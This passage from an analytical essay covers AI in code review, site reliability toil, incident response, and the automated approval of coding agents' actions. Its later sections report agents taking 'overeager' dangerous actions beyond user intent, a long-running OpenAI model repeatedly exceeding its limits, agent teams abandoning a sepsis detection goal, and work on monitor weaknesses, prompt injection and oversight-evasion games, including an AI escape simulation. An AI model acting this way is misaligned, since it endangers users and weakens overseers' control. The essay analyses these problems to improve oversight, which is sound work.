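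In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) describe how such a change could reinforce itself. They used AI to analyse a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, then built a theory with 26 factors and 67 links between them. In this theory, a heavier load makes reviewers read less deeply and reduces their motivation. Because they read less deeply, they learn less about the code and get less practice at judging it, which makes their next reviews worse. AI help can strengthen reviewers' skills, but full automation removes the reading that leads people to understand a system.

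This theory describes what practitioners believe, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Blog posts over-represent enthusiasts and companies with something to sell, and AI may have written some of the posts. The theory is useful here mainly because it explains why two teams could get different results from the same tool. For example, Agarwal and colleagues propose that requiring human approval only for risky changes shortens delays, while requiring it for every change lengthens them.

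GitHub data also complicates the idea that human review is steadily disappearing. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the 14% typical of human-written pull requests. But agents' code gets more independent review than human code only if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer. If that developer counts as the author, it gets less.

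The clearest way to reduce the load is to let some changes through without a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes Meta's RADAR system, which does this by combining fixed policies, a risk score, AI review and automatic tests. RADAR approves and merges changes that look safe and sends riskier ones to people. It has merged hundreds of thousands of changes, and developers later reversed these at a third of the rate of other changes. The median review also took 35% less time than when people did it.

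The reversal rate is low partly because RADAR handles only changes it expects to be safe. A fairer test would randomly assign some of these low-risk changes to human reviewers and compare the results. A more useful finding is that Meta saw no loss of safety when it doubled the risk threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th. The reviewing time RADAR saves depends on how long people used to spend on these easy changes. The Meta team leaves the longer-term effects on review backlogs and missed defects to future work.

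## Has automation reduced the work of running large systems?

After a change goes live, someone has to keep the system running. Engineers have been automating this work for more than twenty years, much longer than AI has been reviewing code. At Google and Facebook, one person came to look after tens of thousands of machines. Yet people who run large services still report that about a third of their work is toil, meaning manual, repetitive work that grows with the service.

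### Why Google limits toil to half an engineer's time

Companies traditionally hired systems administrators to run their computers, largely by hand. More customers meant more alarms, updates and requests, so the team had to grow with the service. Harvieux (2020), a site reliability engineer at Google, gives the example of quota requests, in which people ask for a larger share of storage or computing power. Each request may take only a few minutes to handle, but twice as many users will probably send twice as many requests.

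Toil can also use up the time a team needs to get rid of it. Suppose a team of ten engineers works 400 hours a week and spends half of that on toil. If the service doubles in a year and toil doubles with it, toil fills all 400 hours and nobody has time to write software to reduce it. To keep toil at 200 hours as the service keeps doubling, the team has to halve the toil per unit of service every year. Such growth is realistic for a large company. Google reports that the data centre capacity it needed was at one time doubling almost every 12 months.

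Google therefore has its site reliability engineers (SREs) spend at most half their time on operational work, such as alarms, tickets and manual tasks. They spend the rest on engineering, much of which reduces future toil. The founder of SRE writes in the *Introduction* to Google's book on the subject that a team running a service "needs to code or it will drown".

Managers enforce the cap by tracking how SREs spend their time. If operational work stays above half, managers can send bugs and tickets back to the developers who built the service, or make those developers take turns on call, until the load falls. This gives developers a reason to build services that need less attention. But moving the work to developers doesn't eliminate it, so the total burden falls only if they fix its causes.

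Toil can't easily fall to zero, because somebody has to be on call. Google's SREs typically spend one week of each rotation as the main person on call and another week as the backup. That takes 33% of each person's time in a team of six and 25% in a team of eight, and Google treats these figures as the minimum for toil. In its surveys, SREs reported spending an average of about 33% of their time on toil, though some reported none and others 80%. Their biggest source of toil was non-urgent messages about the service, followed by urgent alarms and then releases.

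Work that requires judgement can also be toil. If a service alerts its engineers several times a day with complicated problems, Google blames the design and counts every response as toil until someone simplifies the service. An AI system that answered those alerts would save time, but it might also let the service's owners put off the redesign.

### Does each machine need less human work?

Google describes one team that automated most of its routine work. The team ran the database behind Google's advertising products and wanted to move it to shared machines, where programs often had to restart. Whenever a main copy of the data restarted, an engineer had to spend 30 to 90 minutes switching to another copy. In 2009 the team automated the switch, which then took less than 30 seconds in 95% of cases. After the move, the team's time spent on routine operations fell by 95%.

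To make this possible, developers outside the team had to change every application that used the database so that it could cope with frequent switches. But the team used the time it saved to automate other tedious jobs, which is what the 50% rule is meant to achieve. The total cost of operating the database eventually fell by nearly 95%.

Automation also helped Google's data-centre networks keep growing. Google couldn't hire engineers fast enough to keep up with failures in an earlier network, so it automated many of the repairs. The next network, Jupiter, was more than six times larger than any before it and had six times as many problems. When a Jupiter switch (a device that directs network traffic) failed, software moved traffic away from it, restarted it, tested it and put it back into service. A technician got involved only if the automated repair failed or if the same switch had failed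 in the past six months.

The automation could work without diagnosing every fault. Engineers spent nearly three years collecting data on more than 650 memory errors to tell software faults from hardware faults. They then decided to restart and reinstall any affected switch, and most recovered. This worked partly because Jupiter had enough spare equipment to lose a switch for a while.

Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues report in *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* that each of Google's site reliability engineers manages a few tens of thousands of machines with the help of Borg, the software that assigns programs to machines. *An Inside Look at Facebook’s Approach to Automation and Human Work*, a Conference Board interview, gives a figure of one data-centre technician per 25,000 servers at Facebook, compared with one per 200 or 500 at most companies. That is 50 to 125 times as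 many servers per technician, though the jobs may differ.

The jobs are probably not the same, though. Facebook (2020) describes a chain of programs that detect a broken server and try to repair it, first with simple fixes and then by reinstalling its software. The programs create a ticket for a technician only if the server needs manual repair. The technicians' ratio leaves out the engineers who write and maintain those programs.

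This also makes it hard to measure progress over time. In *How Many Servers Can One Admin Manage?*, Miller (2009) calculated that Facebook had about 130 servers per engineer, based on 230 engineers and more than 30,000 servers. The figure of 25,000 is about 190 times higher, but it is per technician rather than per engineer, so the difference doesn't reliably measure improvement. Google's *Introduction* says that the number of SREs grows more slowly than the systems they run, but gives no staff numbers. A proper test would track everyone involved in running the same service over time, including the people who write the automation.

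Some physical work still grows with the number of machines, because someone has to replace broken parts. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), Meta is testing robots that swap network cables, reseat hardware and restart servers.

### Automation needs looking after

Automation can stop working when the system around it changes. Google used to take six weeks or more to get a new cluster of machines ready for customers after connecting it to the network. Engineers wrote programs that tested each part of the setup and repaired what they could, which cut the time to a week or two. A central team then took over running the programs for everyone.

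The improvement did not last. The systems were changing more than a thousand times a day, and the people who understood each service no longer ran its setup program. New steps were left out of the programs, new settings caused failures, and setting up a cluster became slow and unreliable again. Google solved this by making each service's team responsible for its part of the automation. It says the new process kept working well even as the number of services and the rate of change seemed to double every year. It doesn't say how many hours the teams spent on upkeep.

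Automation can also repeat a mistake very quickly. At Google, a program was built on the assumption that a machine with an unused first disk had no storage set up and was safe to wipe. Engineers had deliberately left the first disk unused in a large storage system, so the program instantly erased all the data there, though Google had other copies. An engineer following the same rule by hand would probably have erased only one or a few machines before somebody noticed.

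Even so, Google's evidence suggests that automation has greatly reduced the human work each machine needs. By the time of the book, thousands of machines a day were entering service, breaking down or going for repair without any effort from SREs. Yet SREs still spent about a third of their time on toil. The *Introduction* says that a team left to itself should end up with very little operational work, but in practice scale and new features keep SREs busy. Google seems to have used much of the saved effort to run far larger systems, as the law of stretched systems would predict. That was useful to Google and its users, but it means an AI tool could make each task much faster without reducing engineers' overall workload.

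### What engineers report about toil

The longest series of surveys on toil comes from Catchpoint, which sells tools for monitoring internet services. According to Catchpoint's *SRE Report* (2026), a blog post about the results, reported toil gradually declined between 2020 and 2024, then rose in both the 2025 and 2026 reports. The median share of working time spent on toil went from 20% in the 2025 report to 34% in the 2026 report, or from 8 hours to nearly 14 in a 40-hour week.

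Catchpoint's 2025 report uses 301 survey responses from July and August 2024. Its *The SRE Report 2026* (2026) uses 418 from July and August 2025, so even the latest figures predate the most capable AI agents.

Accounts of the earlier increase differ. APMdigest's *Maximizing Resilience* reports that median toil rose from 25% to 30% in the 2025 report, but Catchpoint gives 20% for the same report. The most likely explanation is that 25% and 30% are answers to a separate question about operational work in general, some of which is not toil. If so, it would be wrong to combine the figures and say that toil rose from 25% to 30% to 34%.

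A jump of 14 points in one year is surprisingly large. Catchpoint asked, "Around what percent of your work, on average, is toil?" Respondents had to estimate the answer, and a quarter said 20% or less while another quarter said 50% or more. With several hundred responses each year, chance probably wouldn't move the median by 14 points, but a change in who responded might. The direction of the change is therefore more believable than its size.

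Catchpoint also asked, "Has AI adoption in your organization increased or reduced toil?" It excluded people who had said their organisation had no AI adoption. The answers depended heavily on the respondent's rank.

| Role | Toil decreased | No change | Toil increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual engineers | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Team leads | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| Managers | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Directors | 60% | 29% | 10% |
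| Everyone asked | 49% | 35% | 16% |

More than half of the survey respondents were managers or above, which raised the overall share who saw a decrease. Among engineers and team leads, fewer than four in ten saw a decrease and about a quarter saw an increase.

Catchpoint suggests that each group may be right about the part of the work it sees. Directors benefit from clearer incident reports and shorter meetings, while engineers have to check what the AI produces and recover when an automated step goes wrong. Directors may also want to believe in tools they chose to buy. Engineers probably know better how much manual work remains, because they do it.

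AI reduced toil for many people, while total toil went up. Catchpoint mentions a hypothesis from DORA, a research group at Google, that teams fill the time AI frees up with more operational work. The survey can't confirm this because Catchpoint did not ask how people spent the time they saved.

Other explanations are plausible. AI may have saved time while something else, such as staff cuts, added more work than AI removed. Developers may have used AI to release more changes, some of which broke things. AI also still played a limited part in this kind of work in summer 2025. Only 22% of respondents said their teams used it to spot performance problems, and 18% said their organisation had already deployed AI agents. These tools alone are unlikely to have caused most of the increase.

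Another company's survey is more positive. In Splunk's *State of Observability 2025 Reveals Why Business Growth Runs on Telemetry Data*, 78% of respondents said AI let them spend more time on innovation than on maintenance. Splunk sells monitoring tools too, and the share of time spent on innovation can grow without maintenance hours falling. A company could check whether they fell by recording the hours its teams spend on each kind of task, and the number of changes and alarms, before and after they get an AI tool.

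### How Google uses AI during incidents

Google has measured the effects of some of its tools on incidents. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe what the company has built and divide the use of AI into five levels of autonomy. Software does the monitoring at every level, and the levels differ in who does the rest of the work.

| Level | Investigates | Approves the action | Carries it out | Handles new problems that take many steps |
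|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | AI | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | AI | Person | AI | Person |
| 3 | AI | AI | AI | Person |
| 4 | AI | AI | AI | AI |

Up to level 2, AI can shorten an engineer's work on each incident, but every incident still needs an engineer. From level 3, AI can handle some incidents alone, which leaves fewer for people. At level 3, it may act only in specific situations that engineers have defined in advance. Google moves a tool up a level only after it has done well in tests against what experts did in past incidents.

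One of Google's level 1 tools suggests a likely cause for an incident and ways to check it. For example, it might show that errors began two minutes after a new version went live. In A/B tests, Google provided these suggestions for some incidents but not others, and found that they cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Mitigating an incident means stopping the harm, for example by returning to an older version, even if the underlying fault isn't fixed yet.

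Investigation dashboards had a bigger effect, reducing the average time to mitigate by about 44% for the incidents they support. When something goes wrong, they gather the relevant charts, similar past incidents and instructions on one page, and run automatic checks that different product teams have written.

The 44% figure is harder to interpret than the 10% figure. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not explain how they made the comparison or what share of incidents the dashboards support. Product teams have written more than a hundred of the automatic checks, probably for the kinds of problem they understand best, so the gain may be smaller for other problems. The checks also need upkeep as the products change. AI isn't the only way to make such gains. In Google's earlier experience, engineers with written instructions restored service about three times as fast as those who improvised, cutting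 the time by about two-thirds.

When an alarm goes off, Google's AI Operator investigates several possible causes at once and chooses an action. It works at level 2 for critical operations, which means an engineer has to approve the action, and at level 3 for minor incidents, where it acts alone. After acting, it waits to see whether the alarm clears and, if not, investigates again. If it can't find the cause, or the situation is outside its limits, it calls an engineer and passes on its notes.

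Some incidents that would normally qualify for level 3 still go to a person. Before AI Operator acts, separate software checks the plan and estimates the risk. Moving traffic away from a group of machines might be safe at night but dangerous at the busiest time of day. If the risk looks too high, the software sends the plan to an engineer for approval. This protects users, but AI Operator may save engineers the least work at busy times, which is a problem if many incidents happen then.

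AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how many it resolved without a person or how often it chose the wrong action. They show one case in which it misdiagnosed the problem and failed to stop the harm. Another AI model then criticised its reasoning and filed a bug with a plan to improve it.

People also have to check the tools. Experts confirm the right action for a sample of past incidents, and Google scores the AI against their answers. To make confirming easier, Google suggests an answer when an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects it. This probably takes little time per incident, but it adds work that grows with the number of incidents.

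AI can also find failures that ordinary alarms miss. Google's Detectr does this by grouping complaints from social media, support requests and forums. Google credits it with cutting hundreds of hours from the total time that failures affected customers. Detectr may give engineers more incidents to handle, but users benefit because the failures would have happened anyway.

### Four times as many changes

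Google wants to hold the cost of operations steady while developers work up to four times as fast. A 44% cut in mitigation time per incident would not be enough on its own if incidents rise in proportion to changes and human work rises in proportion to mitigation time. Four times as many incidents at 56% of the time each would take 4 × 0.56, or 2.24, times as much work. To keep the work level, Google would have to cut the time per incident by 75%.

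The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. The two lower rows are based on Google's earlier estimate that about 70% of outages come from changes to a live system, and on the assumption that the number of outages from other causes stays the same.

| Assumptions | Incidents | Average time per incident | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents come from changes, and AI cuts the time by 10% | 4 times | 90% | 3.6 times |
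| All incidents come from changes, and AI cuts the time by 44% | 4 times | 56% | 2.24 times |
| 70% of incidents come from changes, and AI cuts the time by 44% | 3.1 times | 56% | 1.74 times |
| 70% of incidents come from changes, and AI cuts the time by 44% for half of all incidents | 3.1 times | 78% | 2.42 times |

Google could make up the difference by letting AI Operator handle more incidents alone. In the 2.24 case, it would have to handle about 55% of them to keep people's workload constant, and even more if the minor incidents it handles take less time than average.

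Incidents may not rise in proportion to changes. Better testing could make each change less likely to cause trouble, and many small changes may be safer than a few big ones. Google's SREs can also stop releases for the rest of a quarter once a service has used up its error budget, the amount of downtime it is allowed, so a rise in incidents would slow down the changes that cause them. But at the company that tripled its pull requests after telling engineers to use AI, developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before. If the share of changes that cause incidents also stays the same, incidents will rise as fast as changes do. They could rise faster if many changes go live together and interfere with one another.

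Each incident may also take longer to fix. When something breaks, engineers often go back to the last version that worked. But if dozens of other changes have gone live since then, going back could also remove an important security fix, so engineers have to find and disable the faulty change on its own. Google proposes safer ways to release software partly for this reason.

Human work may not be proportional to mitigation time either. An hour-long incident could occupy ten engineers for the whole hour, or one engineer who spends most of it waiting for machines to restart. Engineers also have work to do after an incident. Suppose a team has 10 incidents a week, and each takes an engineer an hour to mitigate and another hour to write up and follow up, for a total of 20 hours. If incidents rose to 40 a week and mitigation time fell by 44%, with no change in follow-up time, the total would be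 62 hours, about three times as much. If AI also halved the follow-up work, the total would still be 42 hours. Google's AI tools can already create follow-up tasks and assign them to engineers, so some saving seems likely.

Being on call takes time even when nothing breaks. If AI Operator handled half of a six-person team's alarms, each engineer would still be on call for two weeks out of every six, though with fewer interruptions. The team would free up whole weeks only if it could share its rota with another team or rely on AI for some shifts. Google aims for no more than two incidents in a shift of 8 to 12 hours, so that engineers have time to investigate each one properly. If a team's incidents rose from one per shift to four, AI Operator would have to handle at least half of them to keep the team within this limit.

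The 2.24 figure is a better guide to harm than to labour. If there are four times as many incidents and each lasts 56% as long, users experience 2.24 times as many hours of disruption, regardless of how many engineers respond. The harm also depends on how serious the incidents are and how many people they affect.

### Keeping people ready to step in

The incidents that AI Operator passes to people will tend to be unfamiliar, and engineers need to know the system well to handle them. In its earlier book, Google accepted Bainbridge's point that people lose this knowledge when automation does the daily work, and recommended regular practice drills. Papapanagiotou and colleagues now argue that artificially preserving manual skills is counterproductive if those skills can't scale. They want SREs to focus on setting limits for AI and testing how well it works.

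This makes sense for routine tasks that people will never need to do again. Few engineers need to practise switching a database to another copy if software has done it reliably for years. It is riskier for diagnosis, because AI Operator hands engineers the incidents it can't diagnose. Engineers who design its limits and study its mistakes will learn something about the system, but perhaps not enough to repair it under pressure. Drills would help, though they take up engineers' time.

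## Can automatic monitors take over the approval of AI agents' actions?

Coding agents used to ask a person before they did anything risky, because a single bad command can do serious damage. Automatic monitors now make many of these decisions, and they catch far more dangerous commands than developers who approve requests out of habit. There is much less evidence on how monitors compare with careful reviewers, and the harm they miss is hard to measure.

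### From permission prompts to a classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, originally showed a permission prompt before it ran a command or changed a file. For example, if a developer asked it to free up disk space, it might propose deleting a folder of old logs, then wait for her to approve or reject the command. She might have to answer dozens or even hundreds of these prompts a day.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that people approve them without looking. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them for approval, so they seem willing to object when they are paying attention. By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had also written rules that let certain commands run without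 a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Auto mode gives these decisions to a classifier, an AI model that labels each proposed action as safe to run or not. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which the company published in March 2026, describes a process with roughly these steps:

1. Claude can read files and edit the project's code without a check, because reading changes nothing and developers can review the edits later.
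2. For most other actions, the classifier gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reasons through the case more carefully and makes a final decision.
4. After a block, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to ask the user.

The careful second look reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the full process, which adds the second look, wrongly blocked 0.4%. Anthropic also tested 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond what the user wanted. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of these, and the full process missed 17%.

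Auto mode became the default on several subscription plans in August 2026. By mid-November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### People and the classifier on the same commands

Before the change, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even when the tester approved the prompt. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands.

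The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Anthropic published both totals and the number of commands that only one of the two caught. The rest of this table can be worked out from those figures.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

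If a command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, the two together would have caught 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%). That is only six more than the classifier alone, a gain of 0.6 percentage points. If each session had 50 prompts and each took five seconds to answer, the testers would have spent 73 hours on prompts, or about 12 hours per extra catch. In ordinary work, dangerous commands are much rarer than one per session, so each extra catch would take far longer.

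A second check is most useful when it fails on different cases from the first. Here, people rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The missed commands seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

Testers also got worse as a session went on. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline fits the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited.

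### How much extra activity would cancel the gain

People let through 910 dangerous commands, and the classifier let through 116. If agents come to propose dangerous commands about 7.8 times as often (910 ÷ 116), the classifier will let through as many as people did.

Auto mode seems to increase activity. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests, though they may have been more productive to begin with. If dangerous commands also rose by 25%, the classifier would let through 145, compared with the 910 that people used to let through, so most of the safety gain would remain. But agents that run for hours without interruption may issue many more commands for each pull request.

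Growth of 7.8 times is quite possible over a longer period. Anthropic's code per engineer has already grown by much more than that since 2024. But the number of dangerous commands won't necessarily grow as fast as the amount of code, because newer models may attempt fewer per task.

The break-even point also depends heavily on how attentive the human approvers had been. The table shows how many times as common dangerous commands could become before the classifier let through as many as the human approvers did. The first column of results uses the classifier's 11% miss rate from the August study, and the second uses the 17% rate from March.

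| Share of dangerous commands that people catch | If the classifier misses 11% | If the classifier misses 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6%, as in the study | 7.8 times | 5.1 times |
| 50% | 4.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 80% | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |

A reviewer who caught 90% would do slightly better than the classifier. A team with reviewers that good would save time by switching to auto mode, but it would let more harm through from the first day.

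Someone also has to review the extra pull requests, so the time that developers save on prompts may cost their colleagues time later.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was judging its own product, and it compared the classifier with a weak alternative. The study measured what people do when prompts keep interrupting them, which is a realistic test of the old system but provides little evidence about careful review. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully, and "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In its August announcement, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

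The testers also had less to lose than real developers, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete her own company's data. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The classifier's miss rate varies widely between tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the project it was protecting, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, a study by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), used requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target or the level of risk was not, such as a request to delete old files that didn't specify which ones.

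| Test | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the August study | 11% |
| 52 real overeager actions, published in March | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests in Ji and colleagues' test, counting only the actions that the classifier checked | 70% |
| The same test, counting all actions that changed something | 81% |

These rates are consistent because the tests contained different kinds of danger. The August study used plainly dangerous commands, while the March test used actions that might have been acceptable if the user had agreed to them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as permitted by the user. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's shared history.

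Ambiguity also causes false alarms. In Ji and colleagues' test, the classifier wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it checked, compared with 0.4% of ordinary actions at Anthropic. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has changed auto mode since then.

The March figure is also uncertain. With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found some of those actions because an employee had rejected them, so the test can't show whether people would have done better.

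Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used an AI model to grade how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious unrequested harm, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual approval sessions, serious harm would have been equally common per session in both modes. Users could also choose their mode, and those with the most to lose may have kept manual approval, as Anthropic had advised. Manual approval sessions would then have done more harm partly because they involved riskier work.

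Another test covered prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions for the agent into something it reads, such as a web page. Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 scenarios ten times each and never succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against recent Claude models with no classifier, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Willison, who has predicted a major security disaster involving coding agents, wants more independent confirmation.

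### Checking what a command does

Some misses come from a lack of information rather than poor judgement. The same clean-up command may delete only temporary files in one project but the source code in another, because the project's settings determine what it removes. A person or classifier with access only to the command can't tell which it will delete.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated environment first. Caper records which files the command changed and whether it tried to connect to the internet, and a model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model flags a problem, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

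On 682 tasks designed to tempt agents into harm, agents with no approval system did harm in 19.7%. Five approval systems that decided from text reduced this only to between 14.8% and 18.8%, while Caper reduced it to 6.7%. Claude Code's auto mode did best of the five, but Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so Anthropic's customers may get different results.

Giving Caper's model a report of the effects also reduced false alarms. In a second set of tasks, each harmful case was paired with a harmless one that had the same request and the same command. The model wrongly blocked 61.8% of the harmless cases without the report and 1% with it. The report raised the cost only from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task.

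Caper can't undo anything that happens outside its isolated environment, so it blocks network access while it tests a command. An agent that has to send an email or update another company's database would need a different safeguard. Wu and colleagues also did not test Caper against attackers who knew how it worked.

### Fewer interruptions at OpenAI

OpenAI offers a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking for permission. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. A reviewing model approved 713 of them and denied 7. After a denial, the agent found another way to proceed in four cases and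 stopped to ask the user in three.

People therefore had to answer 3 requests where they used to answer 720. If that ratio held, Codex could take 240 times as many actions before people had as many requests to answer as they used to. The harm getting through would return to its old level much sooner. The reviewing model missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. If people miss 86.4% of dangerous actions, as in Anthropic's study, about nine times as many dangerous actions would cancel the safety gain. This comparison is rough because the two companies used different tests, but it shows how a company could see very few requests for approval and still have more harm getting through than before.

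### What a small number of alerts can hide

OpenAI also has an AI model read its staff's coding agent sessions afterwards to monitor the agents. The system covered tens of millions of sessions in its first five months, according to results OpenAI published in March 2026. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that about 1,000 sessions triggered a moderate alert and were sent to people for review. Many of these came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. No session triggered the most serious kind of alert, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming by the model.

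Automatic monitoring saves a lot of human effort. A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. If there were 20 million sessions, reading each one for a minute would take about 170 people a full year.

The number of alerts doesn't show how many problems the monitor missed. Suppose all 1,000 alerts were real problems. The monitor missed about 111 problems if it catches 90% of them, and 9,000 if it catches 10%. OpenAI would have seen the same 1,000 alerts in both cases. An even worse monitor would have produced fewer alerts and made the agents look safer.

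Reading a random sample of the unflagged sessions would not help much, because problems are so rare. If the monitor had missed 9,000 problems in 20 million sessions, staff would have to read about 6,700 unflagged sessions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it had missed 111, they would have to read about 540,000.

Planting known problems is much more efficient. With 300 planted cases, OpenAI could estimate a catch rate of around 90% to within about three percentage points. But the estimate would apply only to the kinds of problem somebody had thought to plant.

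OpenAI's only other evidence is that the monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were 20, the monitor probably catches at least 86% of incidents like those. If there were only five, it might catch little more than half. Employees also report only what they notice, so their reports provide little evidence about whether the monitor catches problems that are hard for anyone to see.

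In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, announced that one of its staff and a Redwood Research employee had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of stress-testing. Outside tests like this let OpenAI fix weaknesses that its own alerts would not have shown.

### Monitors that fall behind the agents they watch

A monitor that works well today may work badly on a more capable agent. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods that let people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger AI systems. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the chance that oversight succeeds changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it supervises.

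In one study, language models played four games in which one side tries to avoid oversight and the other tries to provide it. In one game, a model hides a flaw in a computer program and another looks for it. In another, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a third has to pick the right one. The other two games were Mafia, a party game about finding a secret killer, and a simulation of an AI trying to escape from a company.

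Engels and colleagues rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess in which only the difference between two players' scores matters:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score) ÷ 400))

An overseer wins half the time against an opponent with an equal score, about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind, and about 91% when it is 400 points ahead.

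Each model had a score for general ability and separate scores for how well it played each side of each game. In the debates, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the programming game, general ability helped the side hiding flaws much more than the side looking for them, mainly because stronger models more often wrote programs that worked. Hidden flaws that worked were no harder to spot when a stronger model had written them.

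One way to oversee a much stronger model is to work up to it in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the overseer would have a 400-point lead over a model of equal general ability, but the model it must check is stronger by enough to cancel that lead. In a single step, the overseer has a 50% chance of success. With two steps, each has a 76% chance, which gives 58% overall. With four steps, each has an 85% chance, but the overall chance falls to 52%.

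Engels and colleagues used their measurements to estimate the highest success rates oversight could achieve when the strongest model was 400 general points ahead: 51.7% in the debates, 13.5% in Mafia, 10% in the programming game and 9.4% in the escape simulation. The debate figure is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Success generally became less likely as the gap grew.

These percentages are not predictions about auto mode. The games are simple, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers also told the models to try to beat the overseer, whereas coding agents today cause trouble mostly by trying too hard to finish a task. Companies don't have to use a monitor weaker than the agent, and Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising both danger and what the user wanted.

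The most important result for deployed systems is that success depends on the gap in capability between the agent and its monitor, so a monitor that stays the same while agents improve will gradually become less effective. Companies can avoid this by upgrading the monitor along with the agent, but a stronger monitor costs more to run on every action. They may also want people or an older monitor to check the upgraded one before they rely on it.

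### Long tasks and large teams

Most approval systems look at one action at a time, which is less reliable for agents that work for hours or days because a series of acceptable-looking steps can lead to a result that nobody would approve. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after the model repeatedly went beyond its limits in ways that earlier tests had not revealed.

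OpenAI then added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user reviews it. When the company replayed a small set of earlier incidents, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the remaining misses minor. These replays are only a rough test because the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. Reviewing a paused session may also take much longer than answering one prompt, because the user has to work out what the agent has been doing for the past several hours.

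Assigning more agents to check work doesn't necessarily result in more checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams of a manager and eight programmers. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set the goals of catching at least 95% of cases and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

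The agents could not meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget allowed treatment for only 14 of every 100 patients, while 28 had sepsis. The experiment tested which goal the agents would give up. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point.

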